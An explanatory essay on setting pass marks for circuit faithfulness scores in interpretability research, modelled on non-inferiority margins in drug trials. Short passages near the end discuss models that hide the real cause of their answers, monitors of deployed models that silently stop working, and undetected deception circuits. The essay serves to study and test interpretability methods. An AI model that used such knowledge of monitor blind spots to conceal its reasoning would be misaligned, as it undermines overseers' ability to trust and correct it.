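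The usual reply is that patients may get something in exchange, such as fewer side effects. People already accept a small risk of death when they choose surgery to improve their lives, and Willems and colleagues think it is patronising to assume, without asking patients, that they would never make a similar trade in a trial. A margin of zero is not an option because no trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal. Very strict margins can also harm patients by keeping an unnecessarily burdensome treatment in use.

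This reply holds only if the other benefits are real and patients consider them worth the risk. Willems and colleagues found that trials seldom set out to prove such benefits statistically. Only one of the trial protocols they reviewed justified its margin on clinical grounds. The others cited earlier trials with the same margin or gave no reason.

The authors use a trial they work on, PROFID-EHRA, to show how such a margin might be defended. It tests whether certain patients with heart failure after a heart attack can safely go without an implanted defibrillator. In past trials, the death rate with the device was 0.75 times the rate without it, so going without would multiply the rate by 1/0.75, or 1.333. The new trial's margin is 1.336, slightly larger than this best estimate of the device's whole effect. The FDA would instead base M1 on a more pessimistic estimate and then usually set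 a smaller M2.

Willems and colleagues present the permitted loss as modest. They calculate that the trial would fail if the observed death rate without the device were more than about 11% higher, or roughly 5.26% a year instead of 4.75%. But the true rate could be higher than the observed one. A margin of 1.336 corresponds to a true death rate of about 6.3% a year, or 16 extra deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 5. The trial still has a reasonable purpose, because better drugs have reduced the risk of sudden death and the device may help less than it once did. But patients can't judge whether the trade is worthwhile if they see only the smaller figure.

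Willems and colleagues cite Doshi and colleagues, who assessed the patient information leaflets from 50 non-inferiority trials of antibiotics. None of the trials had an explicit clinical justification for its margin, and participants who read the leaflets said only 11 explained the purpose of the study. However, Sengul and colleagues found that the share of trials that used patients' values to justify the margin rose from 0.3% in 2014 to 21% in 2019.

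### Whether guidance changed practice

In 2006 the CONSORT group, which sets reporting standards for clinical trials, recommended that researchers explain how their margin relates to the existing treatment's effect in placebo-controlled trials. Althunian and colleagues found no clear improvement afterwards, and journals that endorsed the standards were not clearly better than others.

The FDA's more detailed instructions had a small effect. Trials used its fixed-margin method for 2.5% of margins up to 2010, when the agency published its draft guidance, and for 8.2% (9 of 110 trials) afterwards. Totton and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of respondents said they followed the guidelines on choosing a margin.

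These figures describe published trials, and companies may give regulators reasons for their margins that never appear in a journal. Many of the trials also tested surgery, devices or ways of organising care, for which drug regulators' guidance may have seemed less relevant. Rehal and colleagues think disagreements between the guidelines may have added to the confusion.

Still, many researchers published margins without justifying them for years after the guidance came out, even in the most prestigious journals, so a sound published method was not enough. Rehal and colleagues want journals to require a justification, and Reinaud and colleagues want trial registers to require the margin before a trial starts. Without such requirements, researchers who ignore the guidance can usually still publish their trials.

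## First step: define exactly what the score measures

A margin in a drug trial applies to a stated outcome in a stated group of patients. A 70% pass mark for a circuit means nothing until researchers define the measurement just as specifically, because the same circuit can score far above or below 70% depending on the method. Mechanistic Validity acknowledges on its page *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* that the score depends on the ablation method and the prompts.

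Researchers have to settle at least six things:

- what they measure about the model's behaviour, such as a logit difference, a probability or the share of right answers
- which prompts they use, including the altered ones
- what they put in place of the activations they remove
- whether they remove whole components (nodes) or single connections between components (edges)
- how they average over prompts
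- whether they clip scores that fall outside the range from 0 to 1

### Logits, probabilities and errors

In the running example, the logit difference was 3.5 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run, for a recovery score of 70%. A researcher could instead measure the probability of "Mary", counting only the two names. A logit difference of $d$ gives "Mary" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.97 in the clean run, 0.62 in the corrupted run and 0.93 in the patched run:

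$$\frac{0.93 - 0.62}{0.97 - 0.62} = \frac{0.31}{0.35} = 89\%$$

The same circuit on the same prompts scores 19 points higher when the score uses probability instead of logit difference. Probability flattens out as it approaches 1, so the last 0.9 of logit difference, which the circuit fails to restore, adds only 0.04 to the probability of "Mary".

Another option is to compare all the output probabilities. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores circuits by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. It divides the circuit's divergence from the full model by the fully ablated model's divergence from the full model, then subtracts the result from 1. In the running example, again counting only the two names, the divergences are 0.016 and 0.356, so the score is 96%. With a 90% pass mark, the circuit would pass on this measure and fail on the other two. Accuracy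 would give no score, because "Mary" is ahead in all three runs and there is no lost accuracy to recover.

The right measure depends on the claim. Logit differences suit a claim about how strongly components push towards an answer, while probabilities suit a claim about what the model is likely to write.

An average can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on less than 1% of Mary and John prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it more than 99% of the time. The 26-head circuit from Wang and colleagues comes close to always choosing the right name. With the other heads replaced by averages, it scored 95.6% on logit difference and matched 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only 15.2% of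 its errors.

Zhang and colleagues then added 63 attention heads at particular token positions. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Someone who wants to know why a model fails should therefore score agreement on its failures separately. High agreement on failures isn't conclusive either, since some other attempts to recover errors did no better than shifting the logits towards the wrong name.

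### Averaging and clipping

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two prompts. Corruption lowers the logit difference by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on the other, and the circuit restores 3.2 and 0.1 of these losses:

| | Gap | Restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-gap prompt | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Small-gap prompt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Average of the two ratios | | | 50% |
| Ratio of the totals | 4.5 | 3.3 | 73% |

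With a 70% pass mark, the circuit fails if the researcher averages the ratios but passes if the researcher divides the totals.

Dividing the totals weights each prompt in proportion to its gap, so here the large-gap prompt counts eight times as much as the other. This can hide failures on prompts where the model has only a weak preference. Averaging the ratios counts every prompt equally, but one prompt with a tiny gap can dominate the average. If corruption lowers the logit difference by 0.01 and the circuit raises it by 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing one average by another, which is the same as dividing the totals. Dividing the totals is probably the safer default, as long as researchers also report how much scores vary between prompts.

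Clipping matters because overshoots can otherwise offset shortfalls in the average. If a circuit recovers 150% of the gap on one prompt and 50% of an equal gap on another, its average is 100%. Clipping each score at 100% lowers the average to 75%. Averaging each score's distance from 100% instead gives an error of 50 percentage points.

One automatically discovered circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested on the Mary and John task scored 149%, which clipping after averaging would reduce to 100%. A score above 100% can mean that the circuit leaves out components that suppress the answer, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also notes, and clipping would hide this.

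Researchers who score circuits of several sizes also need to define how they average the scores across sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a summary score that gives more weight to small circuits, and separately measures how much damage removing the circuit does.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested three published circuits: the Mary and John circuit, one that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

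The published 87% for the Mary and John circuit came from replacing whole heads with averages, at the token positions the circuit specifies. Several small changes moved the score:

- Removing edges instead of whole heads raised the median to well over 100%.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, known as resampling, generally gave lower scores than using averages.
- Ablating at every token position lowered the score.
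- Prompts in which the repeated name came first scored higher.
- Using more prompts to calculate the averages raised the score.
- Averaging the ratios gave a much higher score than dividing the totals, the opposite of the two-prompt example.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Testing more prompts would reduce sampling error but not the differences between methods, because each method requires the circuit to do something different.

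The sports circuit shows why. There are three possible sports, so guessing is right a third of the time, and that is roughly how the model does when averages replace all its activations. Resampling instead brings in activations from an athlete who plays a different sport. These push the model towards a particular wrong answer, and accuracy falls to 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit. (The circuit's discoverers were looking for where the model recalls the sport, not for a complete circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

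Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer, with weights they could read as a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, while replacing it with zeros destroys the information and breaks the program. Both results are correct, but the two tests measure different things. For the Mary and John task, using zeros tests whether the circuit includes the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Using averages over similar prompts leaves that decision in place, so it tests only how the model chooses between names.

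Even "mean ablation" can refer to different tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes its averages over altered prompts for the task, separately at each token position. An average over general text would also remove what the task's prompts have in common, making it a harder test of the same circuit.

Later work has confirmed that these choices can decide whether a circuit passes. Zhang and colleagues tested the Mary and John circuit with three kinds of replacement, using a score that is 0 when everything is ablated:

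| Replacement | Score | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Constants chosen to keep the output close to the model's | 90.6% | 100.0% | 10.0% |
| Activations from another prompt | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |

With a 70% pass mark, the circuit passes two tests and fails one. It reproduces the most errors in the test it fails, so a higher score does not always mean a closer match to the model.

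The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied circuits for copying sequences of words in five language models. For each model, they tested the edges that its circuits shared across several sets of prompts. One test kept only those edges, and the other kept every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one of them. Accuracy was between 22 and 85 percentage points higher on the looser test, with the largest increase in the largest model.

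In the Mary and John circuit, the stricter edge test raised the score instead, probably because the extra connections it removed worked against the right answer. So neither method is always more lenient, and a claim about specific edges needs a test that keeps only those edges.

### When errors cancel

A circuit can also score well because it leaves out several important components whose effects cancel out. Suppose the omitted components contribute +1.5, −1.0 and −0.5 to the logit difference. Removing all three leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the circuit gets a perfect score, even though removing just the first would lower the logit difference by 1.5. The cruder Mary and John circuit, which left out both backup and opposing heads, may have scored higher for this reason.

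Automated searches make the problem worse because they try many combinations of components and keep the ones that score well, which favours combinations whose errors happen to cancel.

One remedy is to remove random subsets of the omitted components. In this example there are eight possible subsets, including the empty one, and six change the output. A stricter remedy is to search for the most damaging subset, but this can reject a good explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weights into simpler parts, explains that even irrelevant parts can each add a little noise. An unrestricted search could pick the parts whose noise adds up on one input. The search therefore has to use the same ablation for a whole batch of inputs, where only a systematic flaw is likely to do much damage.

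Researchers get different scores depending on whether they remove everything outside the circuit, remove random subsets, or search for the worst subset. They need to specify the intervention distribution, which is the population of internal changes they average over, or say that they are reporting a worst case.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far cover only which components matter, but an explanation usually also includes claims about what each component does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test both.

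Suppose a small network reads three numbers and answers "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks, and C is irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program and match each of its steps to a component.
2. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7). The program answers "true".
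3. For D, pick another input that gives the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
4. In (8, 0, 4), the first number passes its check and the second fails. So take A's activation from any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B's from any input whose second number is not, such as (1, 3, 8). The numbers that A and B supposedly ignore come from other random inputs.
5. Take C's activation from any input at all.
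6. Feed these activations into D and record the network's answer.
7. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should affect performance, because each one preserves everything the network supposedly uses. If A also responds to the third number, performance will probably fall. An ordinary ablation test could miss A's response to the third number, because it would leave A untouched as part of the circuit.

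Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's output with a resampled value rather than with zero or an average, because the hypothesis is that the component carries no relevant information, not that the model could do without it. An average may also be a value the component never produces in practice, and the model can respond to it unpredictably.

Causal scrubbing can't rule out every wrong hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single step passes automatically. The test also compares average performance, so gains on some inputs can hide losses on others.

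### The weight-sparse circuits

Few circuits meet this standard, and even some of the simplest found in language models do not. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages over the training text. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

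The pass mark was a prediction error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. This error measures how well the circuit does the task, not how closely it matches the model. In a separate check, removing the circuits badly damaged performance.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Activations that supposedly mean the same thing were interchangeable in some tasks but not in others. In early tests, they also found good results much harder to get when they replaced the irrelevant nodes with randomly drawn activations instead of averages.

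They still defend averages as good enough. Unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also point out that patching would miss more than averages in one task. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name there, so patching would ignore the part of the circuit that copies the name.

A researcher who later replicated the method found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but that the circuits could misrepresent the model. In one test, the researcher replaced the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name with a nonsensical task, answering "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to behave this way. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with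 about 10 for the pronoun task.

Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using a better method. Yet many circuits that met the pass mark gave almost no probability to the right answer on these same-gender sentences.

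The replication mostly used zeros instead of averages because zeros gave smaller circuits, and the researcher accepts that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results therefore don't show that the published circuits are wrong, but they weaken the argument that unusual activations rarely help. Unusual activations may rarely help when ablations are chosen at random, but a search is designed to find the cases where they do.

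The replication also found that the results depend on an easily overlooked setting, the scale of the activations. These models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output, so when a search removes most of the nodes, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. On new sentences, these circuits behaved more like the full model in one case and less like it in another.

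### The specification

Before choosing a pass mark, researchers should write down every choice that could change the score. For the Mary and John circuit, the specification might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | These 26 heads account for GPT-2 small's preference for the right name |
| Measure | Logit difference between the two names, with agreement on the model's errors as a separate score |
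| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names, half with the repeated name first |
| What stays intact | The 26 heads at the token positions the circuit specifies, and all layers other than attention |
| Replacement values | Activations from a random prompt with the same template and three unrelated names |
| Intervention distribution | Random subsets of everything outside the circuit, with a separate score for removing all of it |
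| Zero point | The model with every head ablated |
| Formula | Ratio of the totals, without clipping, plus the spread across prompts |
| Other settings | Whether rescaling is held at its original value |

Defining exactly what the score measures serves the same purpose as stating exactly which effect a drug trial estimates. That statement fixes the outcome, the patients and the comparison before anyone sees the results.

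When the claim doesn't determine a choice, such as whether to use averages or resampling, researchers can run both tests and require the circuit to pass each one. The Mary and John circuit would fail a 70% pass mark under this rule, because it scored 64.4% with resampling.

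## Second step: find what a wrong explanation would score

Once researchers have defined the score, they can measure the floor, which is the score a worthless explanation would get. The distance from the floor to the score of a correct explanation corresponds to M1 in a drug trial. If the pass mark is at or below the floor, worthless explanations would pass.

### The usable range

Take an invented example. A researcher proposes a circuit with 200 edges, then builds 100 random circuits of the same size and scores them on the same prompts with the same ablation. The random circuits average 40%, and 95 of them score below 55%. If 55% is the upper bound for random circuits and a correct circuit would score 100%, the usable range is 45 points. A score of 70% is 15 points above the floor, so it keeps only a third of the range. The pass mark that keeps half is:

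$$55\% + \tfrac{1}{2}(100\% - 55\%) = 77.5\%$$

How strict a 70% pass mark is therefore depends on the floor:

| Floor | Share of the range that 70% keeps | Pass mark that keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 55% | 33% | 77.5% |
| 75% | None | 87.5% |

The last row is a real case, the swap test from Geiger and colleagues.

The choice of half would still need a justification. The FDA uses half partly because a stricter margin would require too many patients, but running a circuit on more prompts usually takes little compute. In this example, the rule also allows a loss of 22.5 points, which could be harmless for one use of the explanation and dangerous for another.

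The floor here is a high percentile of the random scores, whereas M1 comes from a confidence interval around an average. In this example, the average of 100 random circuits is precise to within about 2 points, and using its upper limit of 42% as the floor would lower the half-way mark to 71%. But a researcher defends one circuit, not an average, and a single random circuit could easily score 50%.

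Searching for a circuit raises the floor further. If each random circuit has a 5% chance of scoring above 55%, the best of 20 has a 64% chance of doing so. The fairest floor for a circuit found by search is the score that the same search reaches when there is no real circuit to find. In the replication of the weight-sparse circuits, a search on a nonsensical task found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, which leaves almost no range between the floor and a perfect score.

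### Random circuits of the same size

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) formalized the comparison with random circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built each random circuit from complete paths between the model's input and output, adding paths until it had enough edges. Edges chosen individually at random might not connect the input to the output, and the circuit would then fail for that reason alone. A proposed circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of random ones. To show this with 100 random circuits and a 5% error rate, it had to beat at least 96 of them.

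The team also varied the size of the random circuits. The Mary and John circuit and the Greater-Than circuit both beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, but this is probably due as much to the weakness of random circuits as to the quality of the proposed ones. A random circuit's chance of matching the proposed one was similar to its chance of containing all of it, so leaving out a few important edges may be enough to ruin a random circuit.

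Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests that use no pass mark for faithfulness:

- **Equivalence:** on a given prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
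- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a presumably useless edge that the researchers added at random.

They applied these to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning a program had set the model's weights and the right circuit was known. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit handles Python documentation.

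| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth from the Mary and John circuit had little effect on the faithfulness of either.

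Failures on the equivalence and independence tests are more informative than passes, because a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A small or noisy test will therefore tend to pass a bad circuit. A non-inferiority trial reverses that burden of proof. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

One of their controls also revealed a faulty test. When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the Mary and John circuit or the Greater-Than circuit. It should have done at least as much damage, and it did when the replacement activations were zeros. In a drug trial, the anomaly would be a failure of assay sensitivity, and researchers would not have noticed it without the control.

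By 2026, comparison with random circuits of the same size had become one of several routine validity checks. *MechRL* trains a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and tests it on seven behaviours it was not trained on. Random subgraphs of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven, while the program's circuits scored 0.997 for gendered pronouns and 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Two further checks also supported the program's circuits, since removing them destroyed the behaviours and they contained most or all of the components that people had previously found by hand. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), on how models represent whether something is alive, compares circuits at the size where they first reach 85% faithfulness. These circuits scored between 85.6 and 93.5 points higher than random circuits in four models, so the random ones scored around zero.

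A 70% pass mark is 70 points above a floor of zero, but that floor comes from random circuits, which nobody would propose as an explanation. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and a few hundred chosen at random do almost nothing. A more realistic comparison is a circuit with the same number of edges, chosen by a quick estimate of each edge's importance. *MechRL*'s circuits were at least as faithful as these on nine of ten behaviours, which is stronger evidence than beating random circuits that its search adds something.

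### Untrained models

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need to do the same kind of check by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights and seeing whether it still produces an explanation.

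*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers can produce features that score about as high on interpretability as features from a trained model.

The most extreme result concerns interchange intervention accuracy. To swap a program's variables inside a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to those variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any program under fairly weak assumptions. They also reached 100% accuracy on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights. A wrong explanation can therefore score 100%, so no pass mark is meaningful until researchers restrict the map. Comparing models under the same restriction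 may still be useful, because the team found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed.

Untrained models are a better control for methods that fit something to the activations than for the recovery score. A random network has no learned tendency to predict "Mary", so a circuit has no gap to restore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that leave most of the model intact, such as randomising the weights of a single block, rotating the activations at one layer, or shuffling the labels. Several of these take no more compute than one run of the model. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic test, because the probability that the real result would beat all 20 by chance is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

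### Circuits for other tasks

A circuit can beat random circuits because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. To check for this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than removing a random set with the same number and types of components. But removing another task's circuit hurt it about as much. With one discovery method, accuracy on a task fell on average only 0.7 percentage points more when its own circuit was removed than when another task's was. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

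The circuits overlapped heavily. In one model, all six shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but they varied so much between prompts that it is hard to call any of them the circuit for the task.

These figures measure necessity, so they don't directly give a floor for a recovery score. *GKnow* gives an example for sufficiency, in which a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on the task of predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for that task. The two tasks are closely related, so the model may well use one mechanism for both. The result would undermine a claim that the pronoun circuit is specific to pronouns, but not a claim that it takes part in predicting gender.

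### Deliberately wrong explanations

The hardest control is an explanation that is wrong only in the respect that matters. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether models use the real cause of their answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers.

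Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, and changed the activations along it. In the strongest case, this affected the explanation clearly more than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. That left only about a quarter to two-fifths of the effect to support the claim.

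Explanations in words need a different kind of control, because random text is too obviously wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes editing the facts stored in a model. One edited version has Berlin as the capital of France, and another has London. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but each one's reason is false for the other, and a good faithfulness measure should distinguish the true reason from the false one. Some measures can't do this even in principle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that if a description is scored by how well it can be used to reconstruct the activations, a false description scores as well as a true one when its wording produces the same reconstruction.

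For circuits, researchers can also control how wrong the explanation is. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took published circuits and replaced a fixed share of their edges with others from outside the circuit. The table shows how often the results gave the model's answer on the Mary and John task, and how often they gave a valid year on the Greater-Than task:

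| Edges replaced | Mary and John | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 47.7% | 53.7% |

Both columns level off at around 50%, which for the Mary and John task is about what guessing between the two names would give. On this measure, a 70% pass mark would reject the average Mary and John circuit with a fifth of its edges wrong, but accept the average Greater-Than circuit with the same fault. A table like this shows about how wrong a circuit can be and still pass, as long as the published circuit is roughly right.

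If several controls are relevant to a claim, the floor should be the highest score any of them reaches. A researcher who claims only that a circuit is better than chance can use random circuits as controls, but one who claims to have found the mechanism for a specific task also has to show that the circuit scores higher than circuits for other tasks.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

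A higher score doesn't always mean a better circuit, so a score well above the floor offers only limited reassurance. Geng and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks. Ten used small models from a benchmark called InterpBench, whose circuits are known because the benchmark's creators specified them. The other four used pretrained language models with published circuits.

For each pair of equal-sized circuits, the team measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. On 100 new prompts, they then measured how often each circuit gave the model's answer (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year), always using activations from other prompts as replacements. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

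The first comparison used circuits made by swapping edges, so the errors could not come from a search method. In the models with known circuits, faithfulness scores misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task, when the replacement values came from other prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, the rate reached 70% on one task. On that task, 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one were misranked, and the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

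The team then compared circuits that four automated search methods had found:

| Replacement | Pairs misranked, known circuits | Pairs misranked, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The loss from a wrong choice varied widely. The largest average loss was 11.75 percentage points, for circuits that a method called Edge-SP found in the pretrained models, when the scoring used zeros. That average covers only the misranked pairs, which were 43% of the total. When the scoring used activations from other prompts, the average loss in the pretrained models was between 0.9 and 2.0 points for every method.

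The rates for zeros and averages are high partly because the check on new prompts used a different replacement, always activations from other prompts. The top row of the table gives fairer figures, because both measurements there used the same kind of replacement. Some of those reversals are probably near-ties that 100 prompts can't separate, but others are too large for that. Among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 reversals in pretrained models involved a drop of at least 5 points, as did 1,138 of the 4,787 in models with known circuits.

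Using a different score helped little: logit difference and probability difference misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the pairs in pretrained models, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the ablation itself, which feeds the circuit unusual inputs that affect some circuits more than others. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of those, restoring signals at about 5% of the places where they entered was enough. The result is good evidence about the cause, but scoring circuits with restored signals would not solve the problem, because those signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

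If faithfulness scores rank circuits in the wrong order, a pass mark based on faithfulness alone can't correct it. Suppose circuit A scores 72% and circuit B scores 68%, but B reproduces the model's behaviour better. A 70% pass mark accepts A and rejects B. A 75% mark rejects both and a 65% mark accepts both, so no pass mark accepts only B. A high enough mark can still keep out circuits near the floor, but a circuit that passes also needs to meet a separate requirement, such as agreeing with the model on new prompts, including those the model gets wrong.

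Even both requirements together would not show that a circuit is the only right one, because a wrong circuit that behaves like the right one would score above any floor. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possibility in very small networks and found that many different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters returned circuits with different edges that did the same job.

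### Where the comparison with placebo breaks down

Circuit researchers can find the floor by scoring a worthless circuit in every test. Unlike most drug regulators, they don't need the constancy assumption, which is that an effect measured in earlier trials still holds in the current one. They therefore have little excuse for borrowing a floor from another paper.

The top of the range is harder to measure. In the invented example, we assumed that a correct circuit would score 100%. That is reasonable for the ten models with known circuits, where the right circuit matched between 97.3% and 100% of the model's answers. But the published docstring circuit matched only 34%, and several automatically found circuits did slightly better. Either the published circuit is incomplete or the test disrupts a good circuit, and we can't determine which from the score alone. If a correct circuit could reach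 only 80% in the invented example, the usable range would be 25 points, and a score of 70% would be 60% of the way up that range instead of a third.

Researchers can check the top of the range directly only in models with planted circuits, and relying on these models brings back the constancy problem. Geng and colleagues say that such models lack the full complexity of what language models learn in pretraining. Their results suggest that this matters, since the misranking rate was about twice as high in the pretrained models as in those with planted circuits when the replacements came from other prompts. The tasks and the circuits compared also differed, so the planted circuits may not explain the whole gap. The tests from Shi and colleagues also suggest a difference, because both synthetic circuits passed all three and none of the circuits found in trained models did.

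Planted circuits are most useful for ruling tests out. If a test can't distinguish a right circuit from a wrong one in a small model where the answer is known, researchers have no reason to trust it in a large one. A test that succeeds on the small model may still fail on a large one, so researchers should measure again what a wrong explanation scores on the model they want to explain.

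## Third step: decide how much loss the intended use can bear

A pass mark has to be above the floor, but how far above depends on what people will do with the explanation. The acceptable loss is the largest shortfall from a perfect score that the intended use can bear, and it is the counterpart of M2 in a drug trial. If a use can bear a loss of 15 points, the pass mark is 85%.

Keeping half of the range above the floor would not by itself justify the loss, which matches the EMA's view of retained fractions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to start. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, a loss is acceptable if people can still make the prediction or achieve the goal.

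### What an error costs in each use

**Describing a mechanism.** A wrong description mostly wastes research time, and later work can correct it. Barez and colleagues cite small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things like the rotations of a shape. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, another proposed a different account in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Rejecting a correct description also wastes time, because a team may abandon a sound result.

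**Debugging** can bear a large loss. An engineer who acts on a wrong explanation will probably choose a fix that fails or damages some other ability, but can usually find this out within hours by rerunning the failed prompts and a general test. A false lead therefore does little harm, while rejecting a right explanation could mean losing the only lead.

**Monitoring a deployed model.** A monitor's error rates apply to every conversation. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will miss 10 a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The developer can measure both rates on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless, and they matter more than the recovery score of the circuit behind the monitor. But the rates can change when users start writing differently, and as Barez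 and colleagues point out, a monitor that has stopped working raises no error.

**Claiming that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour.** Accepting a wrong claim could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and the mistake may go unnoticed until harm occurs. Rejecting a right claim means more testing or a delayed release. The recovery score also suits this use poorly, because a circuit that recovers 99% of the preference for "Mary" provides no evidence about whether the model deceives people. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, when one could be in the other 70%.

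### Choosing the mark that costs least

With the costs in hand, researchers can choose the pass mark with the lowest expected cost:

$$C_{\text{false pass}} \times P(\text{false pass}) + C_{\text{false fail}} \times P(\text{false fail})$$

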